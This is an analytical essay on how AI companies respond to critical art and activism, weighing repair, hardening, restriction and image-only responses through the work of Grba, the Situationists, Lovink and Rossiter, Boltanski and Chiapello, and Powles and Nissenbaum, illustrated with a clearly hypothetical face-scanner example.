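# How AI companies absorb critical art and activism: better systems or a better public image?

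## What recuperation means and what would count as improvement

Art about artificial intelligence became widely visible in the second half of the 2010s, and some of it exposes faults in systems that companies sell. One artist shows that face-recognition software fails on certain groups of people, and another shows that developers filled a training dataset with photographs of people who never agreed to be included. Companies sometimes correct the fault, which usually makes the product easier to sell. Critics call this recuperation, the process by which an institution takes up a criticism of itself and turns it to its own use.

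In *Lures of Engagement* (2022), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, compares two projects on face recognition. In Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face classifiers. Training Humans, an exhibition by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, was about the pictures that developers use to train such software. Grba asks whether an activist work should end up improving a company's profitable code and helping mend its public image, without necessarily raising its technical and ethical standards, or whether it should disrupt corporate practice at a level that has political consequences.

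Grba (2024), in *Computer vision in tactical artificial intelligence art*, asked again, and the wording had shifted. In 2022 he wanted to know whether art *should* disrupt corporate AI; two years later, whether it *could*, with lasting and desirable social effects. By then he thought that many works praised by academics had produced no noticeable long-term change. (Copies of both papers went up on the preprint server arXiv in February 2026, which makes them look newer than they are. They comment on AI as it stood in 2022 and 2024.)

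### Where the word comes from

Recuperation got its political meaning from the Situationist International, a small group of European artists and theorists formed in 1957. In everyday French, *récupérer* means to recover or salvage. *Preliminaries Toward Defining a Unitary Revolutionary Program*, written in July 1960 by Guy Debord and Daniel Blanchard (under the pen name Pierre Canjuers), is usually cited as the first political use of the term in print. They argued that capitalism takes over some art outright to condition the population, and grants other art a protected zone of pure creativity that serves as an alibi for the lack of freedom everywhere else.

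*Préliminaires pour une définition de l'unité du programme révolutionnaire* uses *récupéré* where the English translation has "coopted". A few paragraphs earlier, the French text uses the noun, *récupération*, when discussing the ordinary work of offices and laboratories, which capitalism must organise to exploit fully. So from the start, the word covered putting something useful to work as well as taming dissent.

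The Situationists soon drew a harsher conclusion, writing in *All the King's Men* (1963) that power "creates nothing; it coopts". Their target was surrealism, which in their view had ended up criticising the "spectacle" from inside it. The spectacle was their name for a society in which people relate to one another mainly as spectators. They held that any internal improvement of the spectacle gets translated into the language of power.

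Under a strict definition of recuperation, a company that fixes a fault at its critics' request has absorbed them by doing so, whatever tests of the system show. A revolutionary may reasonably hold this view, but it doesn't help much in telling good outcomes from bad ones, because every outcome short of revolution confirms it. For that purpose, it is better to ask separately whether the company responded, whether the system changed, and whether the change met the critic's request.

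The opposite of recuperation is détournement, which in French suggests diversion or hijacking. The Situationists defined it in *Détournement as Negation and Prelude* (1959) as the reuse of existing artistic elements in a new ensemble. Each element loses its old importance, and sometimes its old meaning entirely, and gains a new meaning from the whole. Their examples included Asger Jorn's altered paintings and *Mémoires*, a book Debord and Jorn assembled entirely from prefabricated material.

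Jake Elwes did something similar with AI in *Zizi - Queering the Dataset* (2019), taking a face generator trained on a dataset by the chip maker Nvidia and retraining it on about 1,000 portraits of drag performers. Companies can also turn such critique to their own ends. Grba warned that if they took this critique seriously, they might use it to normalise bias against LGBTQ+ people in a more refined form instead of correcting it. But the Situationist Mustapha Khayati called words insubordinate in *Captive Words* (1966) and argued that power can never wholly coopt their meaning.

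Recuperation can be sincere. The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello studied how firms reacted to the "artistic critique" of capitalism, roughly the complaint that hierarchy stifles freedom and creativity. According to Sebastian Budgen's summary in *A New Spirit of Capitalism*, firms brought in team-working, multi-skilling and flatter management, partly to restore authority and profits and partly to answer that complaint. They disarmed the challenge by meeting its demands in ways compatible with profit. If Boltanski and Chiapello are right, a company can absorb its critics by making a real change.

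### Tactical media, audits and two kinds of washing

Tactical media are short, low-cost interventions by artists and activists that use a medium or technology against those who control it. In *The ABC of Tactical Media*, Garcia and Lovink (1997) described people who feel aggrieved by the wider culture, or excluded from it, and who use cheap media such as camcorders and public access cable. They took the word "tactical" from Michel de Certeau, a French theorist of everyday life who contrasted the strategies of the strong with the tricks the weak use to get by. One of their examples is the Polish artist Krzysztof Wodiczko, who saw the squares and stations where displaced people gather as new public forums for making statements. Garcia and Lovink also acknowledged that tactical practitioners depend on opposition, so they fall into crisis when they beat an enemy.

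Grba calls tactical media art "tactical AI art" when it uses or targets AI systems. In Alexander Peterhaensel's installation *Smile to Vote* (2017–2019), for example, a camera in a voting booth photographs the visitor. Software then compares the face with portraits of party members and candidates and votes on the visitor's behalf.

In 2022 Grba wrote that for tactical media total victory and structural transformation are neither desirable nor really attainable. By 2024 he thought the word "tactical" hedged too much, because an artwork with an ethical accusation at its core at least implies a call to action. When a company announces a software fix, that might be about as much as the artist could hope for on the earlier view, but it looks inadequate on the later one. In both papers he also worries about recuperation, drawing on Geert Lovink and Ned Rossiter's point that artists who reveal a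 system's weaknesses leave their achievements open to exploitation.

An external audit is a test of a company's system by people who don't work for the company. Gender Shades is one, though Grba finds "artistic overtones" in it, so the line between an audit and an artwork isn't always clear.

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language, principles or projects to gain trust or avoid regulation without a matching change in conduct. For example, a company might publish a fairness charter but keep selling the same product to the same buyers on the same terms. Art washing is the use of artists or artworks to improve the reputation of a company or product, as when a surveillance firm pays for a museum show of computer-generated portraits. According to Grba, the AI industry has sponsored and promoted AI art for marketing and public relations since the mid-2010s. Unlike ethics washing, which by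 definition leaves conduct unchanged, art washing can happen while a company is also improving its product.

### Four responses to one faulty scanner

Grba's question conflates two outcomes, a better product and a better image, and at least four are worth distinguishing. A hypothetical example shows how they differ.

A company sells a face scanner that opens the front doors of apartment blocks. It wrongly refuses 2% of attempts by lighter-skinned tenants and 20% of attempts by darker-skinned tenants. The error gap, the difference in error rate between the groups a system serves worst and best, is 18 percentage points. The scanner also logs every face that passes it. An artist who lives in one of the blocks films her neighbours stuck outside and projects the film onto the company's headquarters. She then publishes a face-paint pattern that keeps the wearer out of the log 70% of the time.

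The company could retrain the scanner on a wider range of faces, so that the error rates fall to 1 and 5 in 100 and the gap falls to 4 points. This is repair, a measurable change to the system that reduces the flaw the critic exposed. A smaller gap alone does not prove that the system has improved. The company could also shrink the gap from 18 points to 8 by making the scanner stricter with lighter-skinned tenants, so that it refuses 12 in 100 of their attempts, but this would not make it easier for anyone to get home.

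Or the engineers could download the artist's own pictures of painted faces and train the scanner on them, after which the paint works only 10 times in 100. Hardening is a change that makes the system work better against the critic's own method of resisting or disrupting it. A real example of such a method is Zach Blas's *Facial Weaponization Suite* (2011–2014), which attempted to obstruct facial recognition. Grba warns that works that expose weaknesses in face recognition can prompt technical improvements without changing the system's purpose. That could describe either repair or hardening, and he presents it as a general possibility, not a claim about a particular system.

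Restriction means limiting, suspending or withdrawing a system or dataset. Here the company might stop selling the scanner to landlords, or switch off the log. The remaining possibility is an image-only response, which is a statement, sponsorship or campaign with no traceable change to the system. For example, the company might pay for the artist's next exhibition and announce that it is listening, but keep shipping the same software.

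These responses can occur together. A single update might both narrow the error gap and defeat the face paint. The company might also repair the door, answer the complaint about the log with a poster campaign, and withdraw the scanner from schools, where nobody had protested. So the question of how the company responded may need a separate answer for each complaint.

Whether a company's response counts as an improvement depends on who is judging it. A tenant who wants to get through her own front door would call a retrained face scanner a success. Her neighbour, who never wanted a scanner in the building, would call the same update a defeat, because the lockouts were his best argument against the scanner. Now that it works for nearly everyone, the landlord installs a second one in the laundry room. The two tenants reach opposite verdicts from the same measurements, and withdrawing the scanner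 would reverse both. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum have a worry related to the neighbour's, that fixing bias distracts from larger questions. For some critics, accuracy is irrelevant. If they object to software casting people's votes from their faces, making it better at guessing those people's politics does not address the objection.

### What each response would leave behind

| Response | Evidence to look for | What could mislead |
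|---|---|---|
| Repair | Error rates for each group, from the same test on the old and new versions | A gap that narrows because the best-served group now fares worse |
| Hardening | How often the critic's method works on the old and new versions | A test of a different method, or of the old version only |
| Restriction | Dated notices, contracts and product lists | Continued sales to other buyers or under another name |
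| Image-only response | A public statement or sponsorship, with test results that stay the same | A change that outsiders had no means of observing |

An image-only response is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that nothing else changed. If nobody retested the scanner, an outsider can report only that no change came to light. Repair can also be hard to confirm. If a critic publishes her test photographs, the company can use them to check its fix, but it can also tune the scanner to them and do little for other faces. A second test with new photographs guards against this.

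None of these measurements shows whether the critic got what she asked for. To judge that, we need a record of her demand, preferably from before the company answered. Otherwise the company can easily describe the demand as whatever it delivered, or the critic can easily increase her demand afterwards.

### Why a change after a protest need not be its result

If the scanner's update arrives four months after the film, the protest may have caused it. But the engineers may have planned it a year earlier, a large customer may have threatened to leave, or better cameras may have improved every scanner on the market. There is also a selection effect, because critics tend to target products at their worst, when there is more room to improve than to get worse.

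Comparing the criticised system with one that nobody criticised helps to isolate the effect of the protest. Suppose the gap in a rival company's scanner fell from 17 points to 7 over the same months. The criticised scanner improved by 14 points and the rival by 10, so the protest's estimated effect is 4 points, not the 14 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. This estimate assumes that the two scanners would otherwise have improved at the same pace and that the rival ignored the film. If the rival's engineers saw it and hurried to avoid the same embarrassment, the protest's effect was larger than 4 points.

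Dated records can settle some questions that the numbers can't. A development plan that predates the film would be evidence against the artist's influence, and an internal message that cites the film would be evidence for it.

Writers disagree about whether an artwork led to changes in ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million pictures from the internet that researchers have used in machine learning since 2009. In 2019 Crawford and Paglen showed *ImageNet Roulette*, part of their Training Humans project, and some writers have credited it with prompting ImageNet to remove offensive categories. Grba calls that claim purely conjectural. He points out that ImageNet's staff had begun working on the problem in 2018, and that their statement about the improvements mentions neither the artwork nor the public criticism around it.

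The 2018 date is the stronger half of his argument, because an artwork from 2019 cannot have started work that was already under way. The absence of the artwork from the statement is weaker evidence, because institutions have obvious reasons not to credit the people who embarrassed them. *ImageNet Roulette* could still have made the staff move faster or remove more than they had intended. Finding out would require comparing their plans from before the artwork appeared with what they removed and when.

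## The argument that critics repair what they attack

Grba's worry that critics end up serving the companies they criticise rests on *Dawn of the Organised Networks* (Lovink and Rossiter, 2005), an essay that predates the AI systems he applies it to. Geert Lovink had co-written an influential definition of tactical media eight years earlier, and Ned Rossiter lectured at a media research centre at the University of Ulster. Their essay is mainly about how activist networks could last, and only a couple of paragraphs deal with companies profiting from their critics.

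### From short attacks to free repairs

Tactical media projects are brief on purpose. Lovink and Rossiter describe the ideal intervention as a temporary glitch in the system, after which the people behind it disappear. They think short-term thinking also prevails throughout the economy, which they call "post-Fordist" because it has moved from long production runs and steady jobs to short contracts and quick changes of product. A brief attack therefore fits the way its target already works rather than disrupting it. In their view, this is why tactical media meet with "a kind of benign tolerance".

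Lovink and Rossiter then compare tactical artists to modders, players who alter commercial video games. They think both make the mistake of giving away what they know about a system's loopholes and then leaving. They write that capital "thanks the tactical media outfit or nerd-modder for the home improvement".

The essay names no company that repaired a fault after an artist exposed it, and it offers no evidence about what game studios did with modders' discoveries. It was written with blogs, mailing lists and early social networks such as Friendster and Orkut in mind. The comparison may fit AI better than those technologies, because a company can train a model on the very examples it failed on. That is a reason to look for cases, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

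The comparison with modders also fits some artists poorly. A modder usually likes the game and wants to improve it, so a studio that adopts her fix gives her what she wanted. But an artist who thinks face recognition shouldn't exist gains nothing from a more accurate version.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that companies tolerate interventions because both work at the same speed. A one-day strike is also short, but it hurts a factory that keeps no stock because the factory works in short cycles. Companies may tolerate small interventions simply because they are small.

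The targets don't always tolerate such works, either. In *Face to Facebook* (2010), the artists Paolo Cirio and Alessandro Ludovico harvested a million Facebook profiles, picked out 250,000 photographs and posted them as profiles on an invented dating site, Lovely Faces. During the five days the site was online, according to Grba, the artists received several letters from Facebook's lawyers, 11 warnings of legal action and five death threats. Michael Dieter, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, mentions a harsher example, the US arrest of Steve Kurtz, a member of the art collective Critical Art Ensemble. The case against Kurtz eventually collapsed.

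Lovink and Rossiter do say that the alarm bells will start ringing only when tactical media "cranks up its operations", and someone could describe harvesting a million profiles that way. But *Face to Facebook* was a hit-and-run project of exactly the type they thought harmless.

### Networks that stay

Their remedy was the "organised network", a group that operates online like an activist mailing list but lasts like an institution. Rossiter (2004) had already presented the idea in *Organised Networks*, at a University of Surrey conference, as growing out of the limits of both tactical media and older institutions. A year later the two authors still called it a proposal and said that organised networks "do not yet exist".

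Such a network would need its own income, clear lines of accountability, and a way to grow. Much of Lovink and Rossiter's advice is practical. They recommend a non-profit internet provider and backups, perhaps with a mirror site in another country. They warn against leaving the passwords and the domain name with one person, because a quarrel can then end the project. Volunteers can start a network, but eventually somebody will have to earn a wage from it.

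Lovink and Rossiter complain that no global funds exist for global networks, and they look at substitutes for currency. One is a Japanese scheme in which people collect tickets for care that the national health insurance doesn't cover, and can spend them on university fees. They are also angry at investors who preach free content while selling the hardware and software that people need to make it. This is the complaint about home improvement in financial terms, since in both cases some people give work away and others charge for the result.

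They don't explain how an organised network would stop a company from profiting from a critic's discovery. The door scanner example suggests an answer. The artist who lives in the block films her neighbours, publishes her face paint and moves on to her next work. A network with paid staff could keep some test photographs private, retest the scanner with them after the update, and keep demanding that the company switch off the log. The company could still make money from the better scanner, but it would find it harder to claim that the update had settled the criticism.

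Dieter answered Lovink and Rossiter in 2011 in the journal that had published their essay. He argued that organised networks would also have to fit in with the economy. A network that applies for grants must describe itself in terms that funders accept, and this affects how it uses labour, what it counts as success and which of its members benefit. Organised networks could therefore replace one dependence with another. The objection is convincing because Lovink and Rossiter devote a good part of their essay to money but don't identify a source that a network could rely on.

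Dieter also doubted that institution-building is a fair test, since critical media art generally doesn't attempt it. In his view, tactical media have always been about problems more than solutions, and a good work changes how people understand a problem. That's a reasonable defence of art meant to raise a question. It is less convincing when an artist has told a company to withdraw a dataset, because people can check whether the company did so.

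The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Dieter quotes Rossiter's own view, from 2006, that without the tactical "organised networks collapse into stasis".

### Second thoughts

Lovink himself soon sounded less sure that tactical media was being appropriated. *Reloading Tactical Media* (Sholette and Ray, 2008) includes an email exchange with him from the spring of 2007. He considered tactical media unsustainable by definition and did not criticize it for being short-lived. He said there was still "no money" in it and wondered what critics of its appropriation were talking about. He also found it disempowering to hear repeatedly that the system absorbs every form of resistance.

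The artists' lack of money doesn't refute the earlier argument, since we would expect artists who give away valuable knowledge to be poor. But Lovink also described the interest from museums and universities as a mild sell-out, and said that the "military-entertainment complex" had not yet come aboard. If industry wasn't interested, it is hard to see who benefited from the artists' improvements.

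Lovink and Rossiter (2018) reprinted the passage about modders unchanged in *Organization after Social Media*. In another chapter, they are kinder to tactical media, writing that it was "never re-appropriated or institutionalized", although others absorbed its lessons. They credit it with blueprints that other organisations later carried out, but now put more weight on what it failed to keep. Activists had to rent back spaces they had once squatted, and nobody replaced the servers that broke down. Lovink and Rossiter can't name a single success in building an alternative communications system at scale.

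These two chapters conflict, but they could both be right if businesses took particular tricks and left the movement alone. Lovink and Rossiter say that advertising has absorbed the meme, for example. Dieter gives a more detailed example. In 2005 Jonah Peretti ran the Contagious Media Experiments, partly with money from the Eyebeam gallery in New York, to see how jokes and other material spread among bored office workers. Their success helped lead to the website BuzzFeed. A method passed from an art space into a business, but no company repaired anything, and Peretti had said openly that the lessons were for companies as well as activists.

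The remedy also changed. In 2005 the authors said it was time to "scale up". In the introduction to the 2018 book, they describe an organised network as a small group of committed people who get things done together, and admit that the idea runs into trouble once thousands join. They want such groups to encrypt their communications and stay out of sight, rather like secret societies. A small group is more practical for a critic of one company's scanner, because a dozen people can retest a product every year without becoming a mass movement.

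### Giving critics something real

Boltanski and Chiapello's fuller theory of how criticism changes business starts from a historical puzzle. *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (Boltanski and Chiapello, 2002) compares France in 1968–78 with France in 1985–95. In the earlier decade, social movements were aggressive and trade unions very active. Wage-earners gained a larger share of what firms produced, and new laws made their lives more secure. Boltanski (2005) asks how so much could then change so quickly without any real resistance.

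Part of the answer is that firms gave way to the artistic critique of hierarchy. But the changes Budgen lists also include flexible labour systems and subcontracting. An employee might gain some say over how she did her job but lose the assurance that she would still have it next year. As firms answered the complaint about hierarchy, the older complaint about insecurity became harder to press. It helped that the artistic critique had reached younger managers, so some of the people making the concessions believed in them.

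Lovink and Rossiter's account is thin compared with Boltanski and Chiapello's theory. Their critic supplies information and gets nothing in return, whereas Boltanski and Chiapello's critics make demands, and some of them get much of what they asked for. Firms benefit because satisfying one group of critics deprives the others of an ally. For example, the maker of the door scanner might sincerely fix the lockouts and then find that far fewer people protest against the log.

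The theory is also less pessimistic than its reputation suggests, since Boltanski and Chiapello allow that criticism can, under certain conditions, change capitalism itself. In a later essay published by Verso, *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, Boltanski credits feminism, demands for autonomy and a new ecological awareness with winning new freedoms in law, though he calls them contested and fragile. He is more pessimistic about artists, and says in a conversation that e-flux posted that it is "particularly difficult to have a critical function through art".

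The theory has better evidence behind it than the essay on networks, though the evidence is uneven. Boltanski concedes that it is much easier to trace ideology through published works than to study changes in practice. He and Chiapello estimated that the systems praised in the new thinking affected around 20% of French establishments, including the largest. If that's right, most establishments had not changed in this way. The theory is also only about how firms organise work, and companies may not treat complaints about their software the way they treat complaints about their offices.

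### Grba's version

In his 2024 paper, Grba applies the argument to AI art and states it more strongly than the original. He writes that the corporate sector systematically assimilates activist practices and often exploits them, refining or working around the problems that artists identify instead of correcting them. For the door scanner, a workaround might be adding a button to call a guard when the software refuses someone. Tenants would no longer get stuck outside, but the software would be as bad as before.

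Grba's only source for this claim is Lovink and Rossiter's essay. He gives no source for his example, that works exposing weaknesses in face recognition can prompt technical improvements. So the evidence cited for a statement about what AI companies systematically do is two paragraphs in a 2005 essay, and they contain no cases. He may still be right, but the claim is a hypothesis, and other writers shouldn't cite it as a finding.

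In 2022 Grba wrote that artists tend to underestimate how sophisticated this recuperation is, and that "stealthy subversiveness and subterfuge" seem more prudent than spectacle or heavy explanation. He also wanted them to be sceptical about why institutions sponsor art. Two years later he asked for works that reveal who decides what an AI system is for and who benefits. By then he thought that political action brings longer-term change only if enough people adopt it or somebody sustains it, a view close to Lovink and Rossiter's remedy.

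Whether secrecy helps a work depends on what the artist wants. If she has found face paint that defeats a scanner, it keeps working for as long as the company doesn't know about it. If she wants the company to withdraw the scanner, secrecy is useless, because the company can't meet a demand it hasn't heard and nobody else can support it. Grba's own favourite example, Gender Shades, was done openly. He notes that Buolamwini and Gebru published its test set, with encouragement from IBM, so that others could use it to calibrate their systems, and he thinks the project intervened productively in both industry and policy.

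### When would a company be grateful?

A company has reason to thank its critic only if it did not already know about the fault and the repair earns more than it costs. The critic must also want nothing more, or have no way to ask for it. Lovink and Rossiter take these conditions for granted.

Some invented figures for the door scanner show how much depends on it. Suppose the repair costs $300,000.

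| What the engineers knew before the film | New sales from the repair | Contracts the film puts at risk | What the company does | What the film is worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They had not noticed the fault | $500,000 | None | Repairs it | A gain of $200,000 |
| They had already scheduled the repair | $500,000 | None | Repairs it as planned | Nothing |
| They knew, and left it because repair didn't pay | $200,000 | $250,000 | Repairs it to avoid a larger loss | A loss of $100,000 |

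The top row shows the home improvement. In the bottom row the company also repairs the scanner, but only because the film has raised the cost of doing nothing. It spends $300,000 to gain $200,000, and would have been better off without the film. In all three rows, an outsider sees a protest followed by a repair. To tell the rows apart, the outsider would need the company's records of what its engineers knew and what they expected the repair to earn.

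Companies may often already know about the flaws that critics expose. ImageNet's staff had begun work on offensive categories before *ImageNet Roulette* opened. Grba himself says that scientists as well as artists have repeatedly identified the failings of face detection, and that *Gender Shades* drew attention to an established set of problems. He similarly criticises Jake Elwes's drag portraits for showing limits of face generators that he considers well documented. This conflicts with his complaint that artists do unpaid research for companies, since an artwork that reveals only what engineers have already read gives them no new findings. It could still help them by persuading a manager to pay for the repair, but then the artist has contributed pressure, as most protesters intend to.

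The simplest reply to Lovink and Rossiter's point about the critic having nothing more to ask is that some critics want the repair. Buolamwini and Gebru's test set is hard to explain otherwise. If a critic publishes a tool for making classifiers more accurate and companies use it, the critic has succeeded even though the companies have also profited.

The argument works better against a critic who complained about accuracy in order to achieve something else. Once the scanner recognises everyone, she loses her best-known objection, and the company can truthfully say that it listened. The repair doesn't refute any other objections she had. It harms her cause most when she never made them in public, or when she has moved on to another project and nobody is left to make them.

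### Works that act on their audiences

Rita Raley, who wrote *Tactical Media* (2009), thinks this debate starts from the wrong question. In a passage that Dieter quotes, she asks how far tactical media strengthen social relations and how "virtuosic" they are, rather than whether they succeed or fail in transforming structures. She takes the idea of virtuosity from the philosopher Paolo Virno, who uses it for activities that leave no separate product, such as a pianist's performance. For Raley, the spectators are witnesses who complete a work by remembering it.

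Grba, drawing on her book, adds that the effects of such works are often cumulative. These works give people insights and tools that may become useful later. Some deliberately restrict what visitors can do so that they notice how little immediate influence they have over the system.

If Raley is right, a repair takes less away from the artist than Lovink and Rossiter suppose. The company can fix its scanner, but it can't make viewers of the film forget their neighbours stuck outside. Those viewers may ask sharper questions when another landlord proposes a new device. A public repair could even help the artist by confirming that her complaint was true.

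Raley gives no time by which the effect should appear, so its absence at any given point can't disprove the claim. To test for the effect, a researcher could question visitors before they saw a work, afterwards and again a year later, and compare them with similar people who had never seen it. It also matters who comes. Grba thinks that academics are the main consumers and admirers of tactical AI art, and that the general public easily recognises its academic tone as aloofness. He made a similar point in 2022 about Anna Ridler's *Mosaic Virus*, in which the price of Bitcoin alters computer-generated tulips. He thought the work made a clear case, but mainly to people who already had doubts about Bitcoin. Such an audience may enjoy a work without changing its opinions.

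### What would count against the argument

As it stands, Lovink and Rossiter's argument can explain almost any response from a company. Ignoring an artwork can be read as tolerating it, repairing the fault it exposes as benefiting from the criticism, and calling in lawyers as a sign of alarm. Testing the argument would require stating beforehand which outcomes would contradict it.

It would count against the argument if a brief intervention led a company to stop selling a profitable product and the company didn't bring it back under another name, because the critic would not have improved anything for the owner's benefit. So would a repair that cost the company more than it earned, or internal records showing that managers knew of a fault, had decided not to fix it and changed their minds because of the artwork. The argument would be much stronger with a single well-documented case in which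 engineers learned of a fault from an artist, fixed it, sold more of the product and heard no more from her.

Persistence, the proposed remedy, needs its own test because it could fail even if the argument describes the problem correctly. If persistence works, critics who return to the same system year after year should get companies to accept a loss more often than critics who make one work and leave. A researcher could collect both kinds of case and compare how often this happened, but the comparison would be biased. A campaign that succeeds in a month has no reason to continue for five years, so the long campaigns would mostly be those that faced the most stubborn companies, and persistence would look less effective than it is.

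## The argument that fixing bias distracts from larger questions

In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (December 2018), legal scholar Julia Powles and philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum called AI bias real but also "a captivating diversion". Suppose the artist who filmed her neighbours stays, as Lovink and Rossiter wanted critics to do, and starts a group that retests the door scanner every year. By Powles and Nissenbaum's argument, she may still be helping the company even if she gets every repair she asks for.

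They complained that academics and businesses had rushed to define fairness in mathematical terms. This mattered more because people in law, ethics and the media deferred to the engineers, and their own ideas about AI became just as narrow.

### Three objections to fixing bias

In their view, bias is a social problem, and treating it as a computational one hides its causes. In a talk that May at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Powles had explained that software learns discrimination from a world with a history of it, and that further biases can then emerge and compound. She said that such systems run "a loop on the past" and present it as the future. In *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), the sociologist Mike Zajko makes the related point that sociologists have long had more specific terms and theories for much of what people now discuss as AI bias.

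Suppose, for example, that a landlord buys a program that screens tenants by predicting who will be evicted. If landlords used to evict Black tenants sooner than white tenants for the same unpaid rent, the program will rate Black applicants as a worse risk. Engineers can adjust the scores, but they have no correct records to train the program on, because nobody knows whom fair landlords would have evicted.

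The door scanner is different because it checks a fact, whether the person at the door is the tenant, and more photographs of darker-skinned faces will help the software get this right. So the objection is strong against programs that predict how people and institutions will behave, but weaker against programs that match faces.

Powles and Nissenbaum next object to fixing bias even when the fix works. Their example is a facial recognition system that performs poorly on women of colour because too few of them appear in the training data or work among the designers. Equalising the numbers, they write, "merely co-opts designers in perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification". They argue that it makes people easier for machines to read and exposes minorities in particular to more harm.

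The door scanner's invented error rates can illustrate this argument if we assume that each group of tenants makes 1,000 attempts and that the log can name only the people the scanner recognises.

| Version of the scanner | Darker-skinned tenants refused | Lighter-skinned tenants refused | Error gap | Total refused | Named entries in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 20 | 18 points | 220 | 1,780 |
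| Retrained on more faces | 50 | 10 | 4 points | 60 | 1,940 |
| Adjusted so that both groups fare equally | 110 | 110 | 0 points | 220 | 1,780 |

After retraining, the landlord has 160 more named entries, 150 of them for darker-skinned tenants. The people who complained about the lockouts therefore bear almost all of the extra surveillance. They also get through their front door 150 more times, which Powles and Nissenbaum leave out of their argument.

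Poor recognition also protects people less often than the argument implies. When police search a database for a suspect's face, bad software can miss the suspect or pick out an innocent person. Retraining the software would make a minority easier to track but reduce the number of innocent people the police question. Which effect matters more depends on what the police do with a correct match.

Powles said in her talk that it was "rather perverse" to respond to a recent MIT study of commercial facial recognition by improving the systems, because that would make it easier to watch the groups the systems had failed to recognise. She evidently meant Gender Shades, for which Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that identifies people. A better gender classifier doesn't by itself help anyone follow a named individual, although a company could use the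 same new photographs to improve both products.

Powles and Nissenbaum worry most that the debate over bias crowds out other debates. They want people to discuss the gap between the harm automated systems do to society and what their owners gain, and to ask, "Should we be building these systems at all?"

This is a claim about attention, and they don't offer figures for it. Powles did suggest in her talk how the diversion could happen. She said it was hard to get funding for some of the questions that academics ought to ask, and that she knew of no computer science group in AI research without members who also worked half-time for a technology company. Such researchers might prefer a question about error rates, which their employer wants answered, to a question about whether the product should exist. Her evidence is her own experience of academia, so it doesn't show how much attention is diverted.

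### Admitting bias as a strategic concession

The essay's most original argument explains why a company would admit to bias. Companies describe a future in which AI inevitably spreads everywhere. Powles and Nissenbaum write that, against that background, acknowledging bias can be a "strategic concession" that makes the challenge to AI look smaller than it is.

The maker of the door scanner might tell a tenants' meeting that the product has a bias problem and that its engineers are working on it. The tenants ask how large the problem is, how soon the engineers will fix it, and who will check. These are sensible questions, but in asking them the tenants assume that the scanner will stay. The company has given up its claim that the product is fair but kept the contract, which matters more to it. Powles and Nissenbaum say that the public then comes to expect bias, like job losses and safety hazards,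 as one of the harms that come with innovation.

Powles and Nissenbaum think it helps companies that nobody can fully solve bias by technical means. If the problem never goes away, a company can always announce some progress on it, and each announcement makes the product look more established. They add that companies can claim relative gains in fairness as victories even when they have only redistributed the harm. The bottom row of the table shows an extreme case, in which the error gap has disappeared but the scanner locks out exactly as many people as before.

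This argument doesn't depend on bad faith. The engineers may care a great deal about the tenants, and the manager who admits the fault may be telling the truth. Powles and Nissenbaum say only that the admission "can be seen as" strategic, and they focus on its effect on the debate. Their hedged claim is hard to refute because outsiders can't tell a frank admission from a calculated one.

Still, outsiders can test the idea that admitting bias protects the product. If it does, companies should discuss error rates willingly but resist any discussion of withdrawing the product. A company that admits to bias and then gives up a profitable market because of it doesn't fit this pattern.

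### How ethics washing differs

People often cite the diversion argument and the charge of ethics washing together, but the two need different evidence. Powles and Nissenbaum argue that a sincere and successful repair can serve the company. Someone who accuses a company of ethics washing says the repair is missing or only for show. If independent tests found that the door scanner had improved, that accusation would fail, at least for the lockouts, while Powles and Nissenbaum's argument would apply in full.

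In her talk, Powles did come close to accusing companies of ethics washing. She said that "AI for Good" and "Data for Good" initiatives are for the most part "merely a play to legitimize" large companies' hoards of data. She also harshly criticized bodies that bring companies and civil society together, such as the industry-led Partnership on AI. She pointed out that people distrust state regulation partly because companies lobby the state, and that these bodies invite the lobbyists in directly. Based on some ten years of internet governance, she predicted that everyone would worry so much about participation that they would do nothing of substance.

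Powles didn't use the phrase "ethics washing", and she was making a forecast rather than assessing a particular programme. Her essay with Nissenbaum comes closest to the charge in its remark about redistributed harm, but even in that case the system has changed. The talk is the appropriate source for her point about charitable projects as cover.

Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, gave one of the main early accounts of ethics washing in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He argued that ethics was becoming an easy substitute for government regulation, and he listed conditions that a serious ethical commitment should meet. Among other things, a company should involve outsiders from early on, have independent oversight, explain how it reached its decisions, and make clear what happens when its principles conflict with the law. A fairness charter that the scanner company wrote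 alone, with no way for tenants to complain, would not meet these conditions. The conditions are useful because outsiders can check them, but they only test the company's procedure, so a company could meet every one and still sell a scanner that locks people out.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) that the industry had promoted the language of ethical AI to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame described three possible regimes, in which governments leave ethics to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do little damage to profits, or curb or ban a technology. According to Ochigame, technology companies tend to support voluntary principles and mild rules and to oppose bans.

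In this scheme, ethics washing is mainly a danger under voluntary principles, because nobody can force a company to keep its promises. Powles and Nissenbaum's worry applies just as much to mild rules that companies obey. A law requiring all face scanners to have only a small gap in error rates between groups would make companies actually fix them, but it would also give the scanners official approval.

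Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, replied to the critics in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that companies use ethical language as a façade for self-regulation, but she objected to what she called "ethics bashing", in which some opponents dismiss ethics altogether, as if it consisted of advisory boards and corporate charters. She describes moral philosophy as a way of reasoning about which policies are right, and a company's misuse of the word "ethics" doesn't make that reasoning worthless.

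Bietti's reply matters for anyone who agrees with Powles and Nissenbaum, because whether to build a system at all is a moral question. A tenant who says that nobody should have to show their face to a machine to get home is making an ethical argument. If her allies have spent years treating ethical arguments as public relations, they will find it harder to defend hers. Bietti's distinction doesn't show that any particular ethics board is more than public relations, though. We would need surveys and case records to find out how many companies' ethics projects are empty.

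### People who need the system to work now

Powles and Nissenbaum write as if society had yet to decide about these systems, but for many people someone else has already decided. Silk (2022), in *Correcting Bias in A.I*, describes a protest the previous October by Uber drivers who called the company's identity check racist. The software failed to recognise many Black drivers, and drivers couldn't work without passing the check.

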